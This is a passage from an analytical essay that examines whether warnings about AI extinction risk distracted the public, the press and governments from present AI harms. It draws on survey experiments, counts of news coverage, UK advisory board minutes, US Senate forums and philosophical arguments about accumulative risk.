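Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential risk had the expected direct effect. They raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim depends on what the same headlines did to people's views of immediate risks:

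| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | Rating of immediate risks | Effect of existential headlines | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| May | As above | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
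| June | As above | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| June | As above | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| June | As above | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 and a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

Only one of the seven effects is a fall. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After the correction, this result just missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in June. A rough calculation from the published June figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May. However, the June experiment had no British participants, so a fall confined to Britain remains possible.

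In the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the existential harm was a catastrophe for humanity. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small changes in these ratings.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is different from following the news for months. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing a little more about the subject. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender.

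Campaigners have struggled to interest people in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public involvement in AI policy, reported that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for effective messages, not testing whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, but warnings that barely hold people's attention are unlikely to displace other worries.

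The evidence therefore contradicts the claim about the public, at least in the short term. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further, citing the experiments and concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

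### The press

Several critics blamed journalists. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues argued that reporters who invite predictions of distant disaster distract from problems AI is causing now. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an "AI panic" in journalism that emphasizes extinction.

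Extinction was nevertheless a minor theme in the largest count of coverage by type of risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harm or danger from AI. National news outlets in 27 countries had published them between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count towards more than one kind of risk:

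| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Bias and discrimination alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. Even in Europe, where existential risk got as much coverage as anywhere, it appeared in only 9 per cent of articles.

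These figures are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and they used an OpenAI model to categorise the harms described in them. In a sample they checked by hand, the model had put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. More importantly, Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of coverage, so the figures don't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after the pause letter of March 2023.

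*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The 18 American, British and Indian outlets in the sample went from 132 articles about AI a month to 842. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, so the number of such articles grew about sevenfold. Two readers classified 400 sentences containing that language. They found that specific dangers such as fraud contributed most to the change, but that vague threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. Vague alarm evidently grew alongside reports of concrete harm rather than replacing them. But the second period ended at about the time the extinction statement appeared, too early to show what followed it.

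In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied Swedish opinion articles published up to late October 2023. Of the 74 that were really about AI, 31 dealt with concrete, short-term risks and 11 with hypothetical or existential ones. Both kinds became more common from January 2023, but articles on short-term risks increased more. No politician or campaign group in the sample wrote about long-term risk. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample, published in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A colleague classified it to avoid a conflict of interest.

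Sweden is only one country, and opinion pages are a small part of the news. Still, both comparisons over time give some evidence against the distraction claim, and neither shows coverage of present harms falling. A proper test would count stories about discrimination or surveillance in the same outlets each month before and after the spring of 2023. It would also need to estimate how many of these stories would have appeared without the warnings, because ChatGPT was increasing all kinds of AI coverage.

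### Governments

A survey of citizens cannot settle the claim about governments, because a citizen can rate their concern about bias and extinction at nine out of ten each, while officials have limited time to act on either. A civil servant who spends a week preparing a summit cannot spend the same week on a transparency standard, and a minister can introduce only so many new laws in a parliamentary session. The 2023 warnings also reached Rishi Sunak directly, so they could have changed his priorities without changing public opinion. But a government can hire more people. The summit might have taken staff from existing work, or it might have brought in new money for AI policy that would never have been spent on present harms.

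The best evidence of strain comes from Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on fair and open uses of data. According to minutes of its advisory board (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), staff told the board on 5 September that other parts of government were asking for their help because of the new emphasis on AI safety. They were helping with the Bletchley summit and leading the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. They explained that, for the summit, "safety" meant long-term risks from frontier AI.

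The minutes show that the board was worried about staffing during the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge". It wanted the unit to keep up momentum on algorithmic transparency, its work to get public bodies to publish how they use algorithms. This concern is close to what the distraction claim predicts, and the board knew the unit well. But the minutes do not record that the unit delayed or cancelled any project. At the same meeting, staff confirmed that they would launch a competition in October for ways to reduce bias in AI, and said they were updating guidance on AI in recruitment.

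The board closed four days later. In *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, a former member told Computer Weekly that existential risks seemed to be the focus "at least in the PM's office", and that concentrating on them let the government avoid difficult details about current uses. The department responded that the members' fixed terms had ended. The former member also said that ministers had changed repeatedly since 2018, and that few public bodies had adopted the 2021 transparency standard, which the government did not promote even in its March 2023 white paper. Officials had been neglecting this work before Sunak took up extinction risk, so the warnings cannot fully explain the neglect.

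The funding evidence is also ambiguous. The £100 million that Sunak redirected towards safety came from a plan to build up AI capability, not from work on discrimination, although he could have spent it on that work instead.

In the United States, Congress gave more time to present harms. Of Chuck Schumer's nine forums, listed by the Senate AI Working Group, five dealt mainly with already pressing matters: work; high-impact uses such as hiring; elections; privacy and liability; and transparency and copyright. Only the eighth was about catastrophic risk. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described two hearings at which lawmakers discussed bias, privacy, fraud and misinformation. Biden's executive order directed agencies to address both discrimination and dangerous models.

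Subject headings are a crude measure of attention because they do not show whose evidence counted. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined a different series of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. If advocates for people harmed by AI struggled to be heard there, the choice of whom to invite is at least as likely a reason as talk of extinction.

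*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that federal documents about AI addressed security and robustness (whether systems work reliably) more often than most social and economic risks. That imbalance would disappoint civil-rights groups, but security and robustness cover much more than extinction, and the finding does not show what changed after 2023.

The claim about governments therefore remains largely untested. The British minutes give it some support, but the American record shows that officials could take up both subjects at once. A good test would compare staff hours and budgets for particular programmes, such as the transparency standard, before and after June 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether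 they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Officials with limited time have to choose between present harms and extinction risk only when the two require different work. Some work serves both, such as the red-teaming in Biden's order. Several objectors had argued that dealing with current harms would prepare governments for later ones.

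The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connected present harms more closely to existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two ways AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass critical thresholds. For example, disinformation might destroy trust in public authorities while automation weakened the economy, leaving a society unable to cope with a cyberattack it would once have survived.

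If she is right, people who fear extinction have a reason to care about disinformation now, and work on present harms is partly a way to prevent catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made the more modest argument that present harms could worsen other existential risks, including some that do not come from AI. It called for estimates of how likely each route was, but did not provide them.

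One reply is that accumulated harm is not an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who reserves the term for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". This reply is mostly about definitions, since a civilisation that collapsed slowly would be no better off than one that collapsed suddenly. A more serious difficulty is knowing where the thresholds lie. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and long periods of propaganda, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that harms from AI would build up faster than people could repair them.

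Under the accumulative hypothesis, the present harms that matter most are those that weaken institutions, such as disinformation. A wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match can ruin a life, but it does not bring civilisation closer to collapse. The civil-rights groups that wrote to the White House wanted officials to prevent such arrests for the victims' sake.

Some philosophers object instead to the critics' side of the comparison. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The paper's title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, so calling extinction speculative is not enough to dismiss it. But the principle sets only the point at which a danger deserves some attention. It does not determine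 how a department with ten free staff should divide them between work on pathogens and work on tenant screening.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises both sides for overlooking poorer countries. It accepts that governments should not dismiss existential risk entirely, but objects to treating it as the most important risk, citing disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. It also argues that the immediate harms usually discussed do not adequately reflect what AI could do in the global South. Even if officials divided their time fairly between extinction and the harms best known in Washington and London, they would still leave out poorer countries' problems.
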